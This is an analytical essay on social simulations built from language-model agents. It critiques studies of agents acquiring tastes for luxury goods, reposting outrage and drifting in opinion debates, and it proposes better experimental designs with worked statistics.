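A date in the spending experiment combines a description of something the partner is wearing with a long conversation. A two-by-two design would vary the two separately. Some agents would sit near each other in a café and read the description without speaking. Others would talk by telephone, with no description of clothes. A third group would get both the description and the conversation, and a fourth would get neither. Agents who don't talk would read an equally long text about something else. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

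| Status goods as share of bids (invented numbers) | No conversation | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No item seen | 10% | 14% |
| Item seen | 16% | 32% |

Seeing an item adds 6 points without conversation (16 − 10) and 18 points with it (32 − 14). The main effect of seeing an item is the average of the two:

(6 + 18) / 2 = 12 points

Conversation adds 4 points when agents see nothing (14 − 10) and 16 points when they see an item (32 − 16), so its main effect is:

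(4 + 16) / 2 = 10 points

The interaction measures how much one factor changes the effect of the other:

18 − 6 = 12 points

If the effects of seeing and talking added up, agents who did both would put 10 + 6 + 4 = 20 per cent of their bids on status goods. In this example they put 32 per cent, and the extra 12 points come from the combination. An experiment with only the top-left and bottom-right cells would show a gap of 22 points, but not how much of it came from seeing, from talking or from the combination.

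A large interaction would fit Cross and colleagues' theory, in which a compliment helps make a date's watch a precedent. If instead agents who only saw an item reached 30 per cent, while those who only talked stayed at 12, seeing the item would account for nearly all of the effect, and the agents would mostly be copying whatever the game master showed them.

Some telephone partners would bring up handbags anyway. Dropping those pairs from the analysis would be a mistake, because agents who raise the subject unprompted may already like handbags more. Researchers would have to keep every pair in its original group and report how often the subject came up.

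He and Zhang varied several influences on Anty one at a time, including what its friends said and what it perceived for itself, but did not use a two-by-two design. They removed in turn its memory that coffee left a "very bitter and dry mouth", its planning, its reflections and the description of its identity. Cross and colleagues varied prices, brands and daily events, but never separated the parts of a date.

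| Change to the café | Share of decisions in favour of coffee |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Friends love coffee | 79% |
| Friends mention a new flavour | 71% |
| Friends say polluted water has spoiled the coffee | 27% |
| Friends hate coffee | 20% |
| No bitter taste | 87% |
| No identity | 49% |
| No reflection | 51% |
| Coffee renamed "jory water" | 39% |
| No plans | 32% |

Removing the bitter taste moved Anty's choices by 40 points, more than friendly enthusiasm (32) or friendly disgust (27), so social contact was a strong influence but not the strongest. The made-up drink did somewhat worse than coffee, which suggests that the model's existing associations helped coffee a little, as they seem to help real luxury brands.

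Anty's behaviour also shows why a changed choice can be hard to interpret. Coffee lowered the agent's happiness, a score that the program tracked, but gave it energy to work on its computer. When its friends loved coffee, Anty drank it even without needing the energy, and its average happiness fell from 5.2 to 3.2. Anty explained one of these choices by saying that coffee had "become a part of our brainstorming tradition with Agnes", its girlfriend, which sounds more like wanting company than a taste for coffee.

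The evidence is thin by current standards. Each condition had ten repeats with about seven coffee decisions in each, and He and Zhang give no margins of error, so the small differences may be noise. They also scripted the friends' opinions, whereas the agents on dates came up with their own remarks. And because they changed one thing at a time, they can't tell how the factors affect one another, such as whether praise from friends would still matter to an agent that had never found coffee bitter.

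### Why 500 agents make ten observations

Ten runs of 50 agents produce 500 shopping histories per condition, but for a comparison between conditions they count as ten observations, because the histories within a run are not independent. Suppose one rich agent happens to buy a Chanel bag on the first morning. A partner sees it that evening and bids for one the next day, the price climbs, and all 50 agents face the new price. That one chance purchase has now affected all 50 histories, so they can't be counted as 50 separate observations. The same problem applies to the control, where agents never meet but still share a market.

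A formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If each run has m agents and ρ measures how alike agents in the same run are, from 0 for no more alike than agents in different runs to 1 for identical, then N agents carry as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With N = 500 and m = 50, a modest ρ of 0.1 leaves about 85 independent agents' worth of information. A ρ of 0.5 leaves about 20, and a ρ of 1 leaves 10. Since researchers rarely know ρ in advance, the safe procedure is to compute one average per run and compare the ten averages from each condition. Cross and colleagues' error bars follow this logic, as they show variation across the ten runs.

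Ten runs per condition can be enough when an effect is large. If the dates made no difference, all 184,756 ways of dividing the 20 runs into two groups of ten would be equally likely, and only one of them puts the ten highest shares of luxury spending in the social condition.

Measuring smaller effects and interactions takes more runs, and adding agents to each run helps much less than adding runs. In the invented two-by-two example, if otherwise identical runs had a standard deviation of about 6 points, ten runs in each of the four conditions would give a standard error of about 1.9 points for each main effect and 3.8 for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effects would take four times as many runs.

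### Five tests of a lasting taste

If better controls ruled out all four rival explanations, we could conclude that the dates changed the teacher's preferences in Leibo and colleagues' weak sense, but not necessarily in Bowles's, which requires preferences to persist over time and across situations. Five further tests would show how close the teacher's fondness for handbags comes to meeting Bowles's standard.

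The simplest test is to end the contact. Researchers would tell the teacher that there will be no more dates and keep the market open for another five days. If its bids dropped at once, the teacher was probably buying for the dates. A slow decline would suggest that the relevant memories were appearing less often in its prompts. In Park and colleagues' design, for instance, a record that goes five days without retrieval keeps only about 55 per cent of its recency score. Steady bidding would look more like a taste, but by then the teacher may own several expensive things and remember buying them, and those purchases could sustain the habit even if the dates no longer mattered.

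A second test is to offer the agent goods such as fine bed linen and make clear that nobody else will ever see them. Stigler and Becker's account of fashion predicts little interest, because linen that no one sees brings no distinction. Cross and colleagues' theory allows for more interest, since they think people turn status signals into habits that sometimes continue in private. If the teacher bought the linen, it would no longer need an audience, though it might still be acting on an idea of what "a person like me" owns. If it refused, it would seem to want handbags in order to be seen with them.

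The third test is whether the preference transfers to new goods. On the sixth day, the market could start selling fountain pens, which no date has carried or mentioned. A teacher that wants Chanel bags but ignores the pens has picked up something like a recommendation. If it also bids for elegant pens, it may have acquired a general taste for fine things. Half the pens should be plain but equally expensive, because otherwise a taste for elegance would look the same as a new willingness to spend money.

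The fourth test is to delete every record of the dates and return the teacher to the same market with the same cash and prices. Since the model's weights never changed, a complete deletion must restore the old behaviour, apart from chance variation. If the teacher kept bidding, some trace of the dates must have survived, perhaps in a later reflection that it values beautiful things or in the record of its purchases. Deleting these one at a time would show which of them sustained the bidding.

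Deleting the memories can't settle whether the teacher had acquired a taste. A sceptic might take its return to thrift as proof that it never had one, only a prompt that mentioned handbags. Someone who thinks a taste carried by memory is real would expect the same result. A person who forgot every concert they had attended might well lose their love of music, and nobody would conclude that they had been faking it. Deletion would still be very useful to anyone who wants to undo the change.

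The last test transfers the teacher's memories to another persona instead of deleting them. Researchers would copy the memories of the teacher's dates into the file of, say, a mechanic who has never been on a date, and change the names to fit. A second mechanic would receive equally long memories with no luxury goods in them. If the first mechanic began to bid for handbags as the teacher had, the preference would come mostly from the text of the memories, not the teacher's character. If the first mechanic had the same memories but didn't want handbags, the teacher's taste must have come from persona and memory together.

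A successful transfer would raise the same problem as a forged memory. People who accept that memory can carry a taste would have to accept that anyone can copy one in seconds, which is strange but not contradictory. The problem is harder for those who think a taste has to grow out of experience, because they would have to say that only one of two identical shoppers has the taste.

An agent would meet Bowles's standard if it kept bidding after the dates ended, in private, and for unfamiliar goods, regardless of where its preference was stored. Deletion and transfer instead show what the preference consists of and how easily someone could remove or copy it.

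### An audit of 576 simulations

Other simulations of social life have similar weaknesses. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* audits 576 studies from 350 papers. PIMMUR is an acronym for six principles that the researchers think a simulation should follow to support claims about human behaviour.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
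| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, and not just to figures from the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update a record of events | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | The model can't tell what the study is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on data about people | 36.1% |

Only 14 of the studies met all six principles, and 91.1 per cent broke at least one. The percentages in the table leave out studies that did not give enough information to judge, so the true rates are probably lower.

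To test whether models are unaware of an experiment's purpose, the team showed six recent models each study's instructions and asked them to infer its purpose. The models were right in 65.2 per cent of cases, compared with 50.8 per cent for older models in a pilot, and the team concludes that the problem gets worse as models improve. That is plausible, but the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of papers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A model that recognises an experiment also may not act on that knowledge, and many of the original simulations ran on weaker models than these six. Language models also judged whether the studies met the standard for minimal control. Their agreement with human judges was only moderate, averaging 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

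The team also repeated five published experiments after correcting their designs, and these results are more informative. In one experiment, on the spread of fake news among 30 agents, the original researchers had instructed agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to trust information that fits what one already believes. At the end, 56.1 per cent of agents with that instruction believed the news, compared with 32.8 per cent of agents without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 11.5 to 35.1 percentage points. This interval is a better guide than the published P value of 0.011, because that value is too large for the test statistic reported beside it.

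Another experiment tested the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that groups of three settle into balanced patterns, such as one in which the enemy of my enemy is my friend. The original prompts stated who liked whom and asked each agent whether its opinion of another would become positive or negative. In the new version, agents had distinct personalities and had to work out the relationships by talking. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent. Conversation alone made almost no difference, and the fall came when the team also gave the agents personalities and concealed the theory. Under the original prompts, agents had often mentioned Heider's theory in their reasoning. This is much better evidence that recognising a study can change what agents do than a correct guess about the study would be.

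In a version of the telephone game, the original instructions asked a chain of 15 agents to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". When the team removed those words, the message's meaning drifted significantly faster. The team also says that these agents did not differ from agents told to be inaccurate, but that comparison is inconclusive (P = 0.079) and doesn't show that the two groups behaved alike.

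An experiment on herd behaviour had tested whether an agent changed its answer after seeing a list of other agents' answers. The team replaced the list with a short conversation in which the other agents argued for a particular answer. Across 2,152 questions, the odds that the agent would switch were 1.54 times as high with the list as with the conversation. This suggests that talk can influence agents less than a bare statement of what others have chosen, such as the description of a date's watch in the spending experiment.

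The original result held in the remaining experiment, which examined how networks grow when each newcomer chooses whom to befriend. Real networks often have a few members with very many ties, and the original simulation reproduced this after telling newcomers how many friends everyone had. In the new version, newcomers knew nobody's friend count and talked to every existing member before choosing. The same kind of pattern appeared, and the numbers describing its shape, 1.90 and 2.13, were statistically indistinguishable.

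*The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that such effects "often vanish or reverse" under better designs. Its own results are milder: four of the five effects weakened and one survived. The team chose experiments that had a known flaw and complete public code, so the reruns can't show how many of the 576 studies would change. They do show that one sentence in a prompt can cause much of what looks like social behaviour.

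### How the spending experiment measures up

By these standards, the spending experiment does better than most. It meets the first three principles because its agents have varied personas, talk freely, trade in a shared market and remember what happened. It also does fairly well on minimal control, since agents are not told to admire luxury goods or discuss them. The sentence about a partner's watch may well cause the result, but it is the treatment under study. The audit's rules allow this, just as they allow an anchor in a study of anchoring.

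A bigger concern is that Concordia has agents ask what a person like them would do in this situation. This encourages them to act as their type of person would, which is how people behave according to the theory. Agents in both conditions answer the question, so it can't create the gap alone, but it could make them unusually responsive to what their dates wear. Researchers could test this by rerunning both conditions and simply asking agents to choose a purchase.

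We do not know whether Gemma can tell what the experiment is about, and the audit gives only a rough idea of how likely that is. Models recognised the aim in about 62 per cent of cases for studies of markets and prices, but in only a third of cases for a small group of studies on identity and status. The spending experiment shares features with both kinds of study.

Realism is the study's weakest point. Cross and colleagues compare their results with economic theory, general findings about demand and the Labubu craze, but they don't compare the agents' purchases with those of real people who have started dating.

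Much of this arguably doesn't apply to the study, because the audit expressly exempts studies that ask only how a given group of machines behaves. The claim that Gemma agents buy more luxury goods after going on dates requires no data about people. That is a good defence of the finding that matters for whether agents form preferences, but it doesn't cover the paper's larger aims, which include explaining human status symbols and eventually forecasting trends. It also still matters whether the model is unaware of what is being studied. If an agent buys a handbag because the model has recognised a study of conspicuous consumption, the agent is playing a part, and treating the purchase as evidence of a new preference would be a mistake about the machines themselves.

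The experiment has a further point in its favour, which is clearest beside a simulation with changing preferences built in. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *EconAI*, simulate an economy in which households decide how much to work and spend. A persona module keeps revising each household's recorded preferences and beliefs, and a sentiment index, ESI, tracks its confidence in the economy:

ESIₜ = λ · ESIₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · ESIₜ,LLM

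The last term is the language model's latest reading of the economy, and λ, between 0.8 and 0.95, sets how much weight the past keeps. Suppose that λ is 0.9, a household's index stands at 0.2, and the model now returns a gloomy −0.6 every quarter. The index falls to 0.12, then 0.048, then about −0.017, so it takes three bad quarters to turn negative. A second formula then adjusts the share of income that the household spends, p_c:

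p_c = σ(p_c + β · ESIₜ)

Here β sets the strength of the effect and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. If β is positive, a more confident household spends more and, by a similar formula, works less.

Liu and colleagues tested these parts by removing them. Without the sentiment index, unemployment in the simulated economy became more volatile. This result is useful for understanding the simulator, but it isn't evidence of whether agents form new preferences on their own, because the researchers wrote the rule that links mood to spending. In the handbag market, no formula links a date to a bid, so whatever made the daters spend more had to work through the text in their memories and how Gemma processed it.

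## The same agents with influencers, political posts, donations and coffee orders

If the text of a few dates can raise an agent's bids for a handbag, other text should be able to lower or redirect them. To test this, Cross and colleagues restarted agents that had finished the five-day market and ran them for five more days. On day 6 they added influencers, which were agents prompted to dismiss mainstream luxury as "inauthentic" and praise one of two new styles. Hipster influencers favoured goods such as a vintage film camera and a corduroy blazer, and streetwear influencers favoured a Supreme T-shirt and a sneaker from a designer collaboration. The shoppers went on dates with the influencers, and the new goods went on sale at the same time.

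### New tastes beside old ones

In an example run with hipster influencers, the film camera drew 54 bids on day 10, by far the most of any item, and its price reached between $3,150 and $6,100. In an example run with streetwear influencers, the sneaker sold for as much as $3,400, drew 22 bids on day 10, and had more purchases than any other item. The Chanel bag kept its value in both runs, trading between $2,000 and $3,900 despite the influencers' contempt.

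Cross and colleagues suggest that old memories were competing with new ones. An agent shopping on the morning of day 10 had been on nine dates, at most four with influencers. The other five were in the week when the Chanel bag became fashionable. Criticism of the bag therefore had to overcome a week of earlier memories, which praise for a camera did not. An insult may also be a poor way to remove an agent's preference, because "everyone wants Chanel, and it's so inauthentic" still adds the brand name to memory and says that everyone wants it. Deleting the first week's memories and keeping the influencers' remarks would show which explanation is right. If the older memories were keeping the price high, bids for the bag should fall.

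The camera was introduced at the same time as the influencers, so agents might have wanted it simply because it was new. The streetwear run partly tests this. Demand for hipster goods stayed flat there, so what the influencers praised seems to have mattered more than novelty. But these are single runs, without the averages and error bars of the main market experiment. Also, if each shopper could bid once a round, as few as 11 of them could have placed all 54 bids for the camera.

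Cross and colleagues describe the result as the endogenous formation of subcultures. That description fits individual shoppers, who acquired their taste for film cameras through conversation, better than it fits the population. The researchers chose the taste and wrote it into the influencers' prompts, much as He and Zhang scripted the opinions of Anty's friends about coffee. A subculture should also spread without its founders, which researchers could test by including only one influencer and checking whether agents who never met it began bidding for the camera.

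### Reposting outrage and giving in public

Cross and colleagues also replaced the market with everyday choices and kept the dates. In the political version, an agent saw two videos on social media, one likely to provoke moral outrage and one harmless. One pair showed devastation in Gaza and cake decorating, and another showed a scientist debunking climate denial and a pasta recipe. The agent could repost either video or do nothing. Agents who met nobody did nothing 69 per cent of the time and reposted the outrage video 29 per cent of the time. Agents who went on dates did nothing 57 per cent of the time and reposted the outrage video 42 per cent of the time.

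These figures are too close to tell whether dates changed what the agents liked to repost or merely made them more active. Cross and colleagues take it as evidence against the second explanation that reposts of harmless videos stayed below 3 per cent in both conditions. But solitary agents made about 31 reposts per hundred choices, and 29 of those were outrage. If dates had raised the total to 43 without changing what agents liked to repost, about 40 would have been outrage and about 3 harmless videos. The actual figures were 42 and about 1.

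The published examples of outrage would also appeal mainly to the political left. If Gemma or the Los Angeles personas already leaned that way, dates may only have made agents more willing to show that leaning. Outrage from the political right would be a useful comparison.

In the charity version, agents chose between making a large public gift, making a small anonymous one and refusing. One appeal let them give $100 for a place on a "Wall of Champions" or $20 anonymously. Another offered to read the donor's name on air for $365. Agents chose the large public gift 26 per cent of the time without dates and 35 per cent with them. Because the public gift was also the larger one, the agents may have become more generous, keener on recognition, or both. Offering the same amount with and without the donor's name would help distinguish these explanations.

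Contact moved agents away from doing nothing, although that was the most common response to the videos. If agents simply copied the majority, even more of them would have scrolled past. But a minority habit can spread if it is easier to see than what the majority does. Dates give agents examples of reposting and public giving but very few of abstaining or giving anonymously, because other agents don't see those choices.

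### Reward and imitation

Unlike solitary agents, agents in the social condition also received responses to what they did. Reposting outrage could bring an agent likes from friends who agreed, or lead a childhood friend to unfollow it. An agent that donated publicly might be named in a newsletter and have a friend comment, "Incredibly generous!" The experiment therefore combines two possible influences. An agent that donates again after being thanked may be repeating what worked, while one that donates after hearing about a date's donation may be copying.

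This is a minor problem for Cross and colleagues, whose theory includes both approval and imitation, but it matters more for deciding whether preferences changed. As with the handbag, Stigler and Becker could say that an agent gives more to gain distinction, without valuing charity any more than before. To separate approval from imitation, researchers could let some agents see their dates' donations but get no response to their own, and let others get thanks without learning what anyone else gave.

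*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) partly made this separation. The study simulated a platform like China's Weibo with 558 agents. Some agents' prompts described liking posts as the usual behaviour, some described reposting as usual, and the rest described neither. All the agents also saw running totals of likes and reshares. The agents responded systematically to the descriptions of usual behaviour, while their sensitivity to the totals varied with the situation. Information about what people usually do can therefore have a different effect from information about which posts are popular. Neither kind of information rewards an agent for its own post, so the effect of such rewards would need a separate test.

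Peng and colleagues also warn that a default prompt is not a neutral control, because an agent given no information about other people still has the model's assumptions about them. The 29 per cent of outrage reposts by solitary agents therefore reflects how Gemma responds to these personas and this prompt. The dates added to that baseline.

### Green banners in Kerala

The last pair of experiments compared the Los Angeles personas with a second population from Kerala, in southern India. Agents chose a blue, green, amber, violet or red banner for their social media profile, and ordered coffee with cow's milk, oat milk, almond milk or no milk. These choices also had small social consequences. A popular creator with an amber banner might reshare an agent's photo, or a passer-by might joke, "Oat milk team!"

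The Los Angeles agents chose a wide range of banner colours, and contact moved them towards green and away from violet. In Kerala, green already accounted for more than 70 per cent of choices, compared with 20 per cent if the five colours were chosen equally, and contact raised its share further. Los Angeles agents mostly drank oat milk or black coffee, and contact increased the share of black coffee. Kerala agents overwhelmingly chose cow's milk.

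A leaning this strong limits what contact can do. When seven in ten agents pick green before anyone has met, most dates involve a partner with a green banner, so agents' memories mostly support green. Agents with other banners meet few others who share their choice. Cross and colleagues give a similar account, in which the prior sets the starting point and social influence amplifies it into a convention.

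The preference for cow's milk has some support outside the model, because it fits traditional Indian filter coffee and a survey of coffee drinkers in India. Cross and colleagues offer no such evidence that people in Kerala like green banners. Travel writing about Kerala is full of palm trees and green hills, and a model could choose a green banner from that association alone, without any information about residents' tastes. Models do attach colours to groups of people in stereotyped ways. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), prompts mentioning pink or purple led models to produce female names, often nearly 100 per cent of the time.

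The size of the majority is another reason for suspicion. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, gave six models personas from 14 countries and compared their answers to a values survey with those of real respondents. People used an average of 3.61 different answers per question. Before training on cultural data, the models used more than two but far fewer than people did, and the training narrowed their answers further. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, also found that models answering as people from a given country gave much more uniform answers than real people from that country. They attribute part of the problem to the models' often stereotypical associations between countries and answers.

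Neither study included India or asked about colours, so the green banners could still reflect a real local taste. But I think a stereotype is more likely than a culture where more than 70 per cent of people independently choose the same one of five colours. A survey in Kerala would show which is right. Researchers could also remove the place name from the personas, while keeping the jobs, families and memories, to see whether the preference for green disappears. Either way, the agents leaned towards green before any contact.

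### Amplifying a preference and creating one

Cross and colleagues write that status symbols and conventions "emerge" from interaction. This can mean that interaction strengthened a preference the agents already had, or that it produced one that no agent showed alone. To distinguish the two, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded which of two words an agent chose before any interaction. They then had groups of 24 play a game that rewarded pairs for choosing the same word, and repeated each game 1,000 times. Interaction sometimes amplified the initial preference, sometimes produced a preference in neutral agents and sometimes reversed the original one. For example, agents on four different models started with nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but two models' groups converged on "her"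 and the other two on "his".

A formula from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, shows how the same pull towards the majority can either amplify or create a preference. They repeatedly showed agents everyone else's current opinion and had them choose between two options. The chance of choosing the first option was close to

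P(m) = ½ · (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1)

Here m is the current balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone favours the second option to +1 when everyone favours the first. The bias h is the model's own leaning, β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

With invented values of β = 1.5 and h = 0.28, an agent picks the first option about 70 per cent of the time when opinion is evenly split. Once 70 per cent of the group favours that option, m is 0.4 and the chance rises to about 88 per cent. The group eventually settles near 98 per cent. Interaction has amplified the agents' initial bias, and the winner is predictable from the start. With no bias (h = 0), the group still settles near 93 per cent for one option, but chance decides which.

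De Marzo and colleagues tested Gemma-3-27B, the model behind the dating agents, and found that its bias sometimes determined a group's final opinion regardless of the opinions its members started with. Groups always ended up favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when most agents initially favoured fossil fuels. On whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, groups that started evenly split settled on self-identification, but nearly all groups that started with about 90 per cent favouring biological sex continued to favour it.

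Repeated runs of the same population can therefore show whether contact created a preference. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested this with 48 newly generated songs, which agents judged from titles and lyrics. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents made recommendations independently to measure each song's own appeal. Sixteen groups of 720 could also see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. The independent choices were very stable, but the groups that saw counts ended up with different hits. When the visible counts did not affect the order of the list, Gemma-3-27B moved further from its independent choices than any other model. So contact can give Gemma agents favourites that their independent choices would not have predicted, at least when they see a running total.

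Most of Cross and colleagues' results outside the market look more like amplification.

| Choice | Without contact | With contact | Description that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green banner, Kerala | Over 70% | Higher still | Amplification |
| Cow's milk, Kerala | Clear favourite | Clear favourite | Existing leaning |
| Black coffee, Los Angeles | Already popular | More popular | Amplification |
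| Green banner, Los Angeles | Choices widely spread | More green, less violet | Unclear |
| Outrage reposts | 29% | 42% | Amplification of a minority habit |
| Large public donations | 26% | 35% | Amplification, possibly through reward |
| Film camera or sneaker | Not on sale | Heavy bidding in example runs | New preference, scripted by researchers |

Cross and colleagues present the banners as evidence of path dependence, meaning that a population's history determines which convention it adopts. But Los Angeles and Kerala had different personas from the start, so a difference between them doesn't show that history mattered. Both populations also moved towards green, which suggests that Gemma itself is biased towards that colour. If each Los Angeles run had settled on its own arbitrary colour, the differences would tend to cancel out in the average, but the average moved significantly towards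 green. The most expensive luxury good in the original market is a better candidate for a created preference, because it varied from run to run.

Even a preference created through interaction depends partly on training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends emergence by pointing out that groups can develop a bias when their members show none in isolation. But in Flint and colleagues' simulations, sufficiently large groups that reached agreement always chose the same word for a given model and pair of words. How the model responds to memories had determined the outcome in advance, although no agent's first choice revealed it.

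## A simulated town debates an incinerator: how far assigned opinions move

Assigning agents their initial opinions makes it easier to tell whether contact has changed their minds. In *Beyond Preset Identities*, Zhang, Song and Wang (2026) gave 30 agents positions in a local dispute and measured how far each had moved by the end. In the simulation, the government announces plans for a waste incinerator on a vacant plot in the agents' community. Ten agents support the plant for the sake of jobs and growth, ten are neutral, and ten are environmental advocates who oppose it. On a scale from 1 (economic growth) to 7 (environmental protection), these groups start at 1, 4 and 7 respectively.

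In some runs, a human researcher joins the community as a new resident and argues for one side, using either facts and figures or emotional appeals. One emotional argument for the plant is that denying people jobs means abandoning them. At the end, each agent states its stance and rates its trust in the researcher from 1 to 7. The revised study, from October 2026, has ten GPT-4o runs in each of seven conditions, which include these forms of persuasion, ordinary conversation, and a control with no social contact.

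### Three measures of movement

Let pᵢ be agent i's preset stance, sᵢ its final stance, tᵢ its trust in the researcher, and N the number of agents. The three measures are:

mean departure = (1/N) · Σ |sᵢ − pᵢ|

neutral drift = (average sᵢ of the neutral agents) − 4

low-trust shifts = (number of agents with |sᵢ − pᵢ| ≥ 1 and tᵢ ≤ 3) / N

Suppose a town has four agents. A supporter moves from 1 to 2, one neutral agent moves from 4 to 6, another moves from 4 to 3, and an advocate moves from 7 to 6. The mean departure is (1 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.25. Neutral drift is 0.5, because the two neutral agents moved in opposite directions. If the advocate gave the researcher a trust score of 3 and everyone else gave a 5, 25 per cent of the shifts are low-trust shifts.

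### Agents that talked to nobody

The 30 GPT-4o agents ended up an average of 0.84 points from their preset stances with no social contact, 0.97 points with ordinary conversation, and 1.30 points under the strongest persuasion. Social interaction is therefore not needed to explain most of the movement, even under the strongest persuasion.

The neutral agents drifted 0.69 points towards the environmental side even when alone. The obvious explanation is GPT-4o's pretrained prior, but a debate about an incinerator can't show whether that prior favours the environment or opposes building near people's homes. A debate about a wind farm would help separate the two, because there the environmental argument usually favours building.

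Some of the 0.84 may be noise. An agent that starts at 7 can only move down, and one that starts at 1 can only move up, so random variation in their answers always counts as movement towards the middle. Mean departure can also hide influence. A neutral agent that would have drifted to 5 on its own might hear a good case for the plant and stay at 4, and it would then count as not having moved. The difference between 0.84 and 0.97 shows how little conversation added to total movement, but not how many agents it influenced.

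Conversation plays a larger role in newer models. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), groups of ten agents discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. A six-question survey placed each agent between −1 (against subsidies) and +1 (in favour). Without discussion, every agent with a firmly committed persona stayed on its assigned side in all five models tested. Discussion roughly doubled the average movement for two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Dividing each result by the length of its scale makes the two studies easier to compare.

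| Agents | Movement alone, as share of scale | Movement with contact, as share of scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary conversation about the incinerator | 14.0% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o, strongest persuasion about the incinerator | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, discussion of subsidies | 8.0% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, discussion of subsidies | 13.0% | 25.5% |

About half of the movement among GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents depended on discussion. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents stayed in two separate camps with or without discussion. Each condition had three to five runs. Agents in the control neither heard from others nor wrote their own statements, and writing an argument might shift an agent's stance even if nobody replies.

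Smaller models drift a good deal on their own and further in groups. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) paired every group discussion with a solo run in which the same 25 agents saw only their own earlier replies. The variance in the solo agents' stances fell by 44 per cent on average, and the groups ended with less variance than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. Drift without contact is therefore common, but the finding that conversation adds little to it may hold only for GPT-4o and the incinerator debate.

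A conversation can also contain movement that the other speaker did not cause. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, fitted a model of opinion change to discussions between two agents. Its two main terms are

shift = α · (xⱼ − xᵢ) + β · (b − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the agent's opinion, xⱼ is its partner's, and b is the opinion the language model tends towards on that topic. The first term pulls the agent towards its partner, and the second pulls it towards b. Suppose two agents both start at −1 on a scale from −2 to +2, b is +1.5, and β is 0.4. The first term is zero because the agents agree, but the second is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, so both agents move to 0. An observer might wrongly conclude that the agents had persuaded each other.

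Across six models, the pull towards the model's own leaning explained more of the movement in opinions than any other factor. Interaction mattered relatively more for the two most capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, but Brockers and colleagues point out that this was partly because those models moved so little overall.

### Giving ground without changing sides

Eight of the environmental advocates in the incinerator study moved their stance from 7 to 6 but gave the researcher a trust score of only 3, so each counts as a low-trust shift. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues treated such cases as a paradox and wrote that advanced models "hypocritically alter stances". They now call the pattern selective stance accommodation, meaning that an agent accepts part of an argument without changing sides.

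The new description fits better because an advocate at 6 still opposes the incinerator and can concede a point to someone they distrust without being hypocritical. For example, a person can think a lobbyist is dishonest and still accept that the town needs jobs.

It is less clear that these agents needed a speaker at all, because agents with no contact also moved. The published averages limit how much of that movement could have come from the two committed camps. The ten neutral agents must account for at least 6.9 of the 25.2 points, which leaves at most 18.3 for the other 20 agents, or about 0.9 each. A committed agent left alone might therefore move roughly one point. If supporters of the plant did most of that moving, as GPT-4o's environmental leaning would suggest, eight advocates slipping to 6 would be more surprising. The right comparison is with how often advocates slip to 6 when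 nobody speaks to them.

Mean departure can't distinguish agents that soften their position from agents that change sides. Six advocates who each move from 7 to 6 add as much to it as one who moves from 7 to 1. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues therefore also report the share of agents that stay on their assigned side. For Claude Opus 5, discussion reduced that share from 100 to 60 per cent. The same models can thus keep their assigned side when alone and abandon it in a group, which would be easy to miss in an average.

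### Why Llama moved ten times as far as Gemini

Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with other models under persuasion. Mean departure was between 0.13 and 0.20 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and between 1.9 and 2.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, which might suggest that Gemini is hard to persuade and Llama is easy to persuade.

But Llama's figure is close to what we would expect if its agents' answers were unrelated to their assigned camps. If all 30 agents answered 4, supporters and advocates would be 3 points from their preset stances and neutral agents would be 0 points away, for a mean departure of exactly 2. Any other set of answers unrelated to the camps would give a higher mean. This is only a suspicion, because the same average could come from agents that each moved two points but whose answers still depended on their camps. Llama's trust ratings strengthen the suspicion, because they averaged at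 least 6.8 out of 7 whichever side the researcher took and whatever style of argument they used. That looks more like a tendency to give agreeable answers than a judgement about the speaker.

Other experiments with Llama models support this. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested whether changes in an agent's stated stance lasted through eight unrelated interactions. Persuasion made lasting changes more common for GPT and Mistral models, but Llama agents changed their stance most often when nobody used a persuasion tactic. Brockers and colleagues tested the same Llama-3.1-8B model and found that its tendency to agree with whatever statement it was shown had an effect comparable to the other speaker's.

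Agreeable ratings also explain a result that Zhang and colleagues first attributed to model size. They reported that smaller models change their stance only when they trust the speaker, based on Llama agents never shifting when their trust was low. But Llama's trust scores were so high that hardly any of its agents could have counted as distrustful. In two of the four persuasion conditions, agents running on Qwen-3-8B, the other small model, did shift despite low trust.

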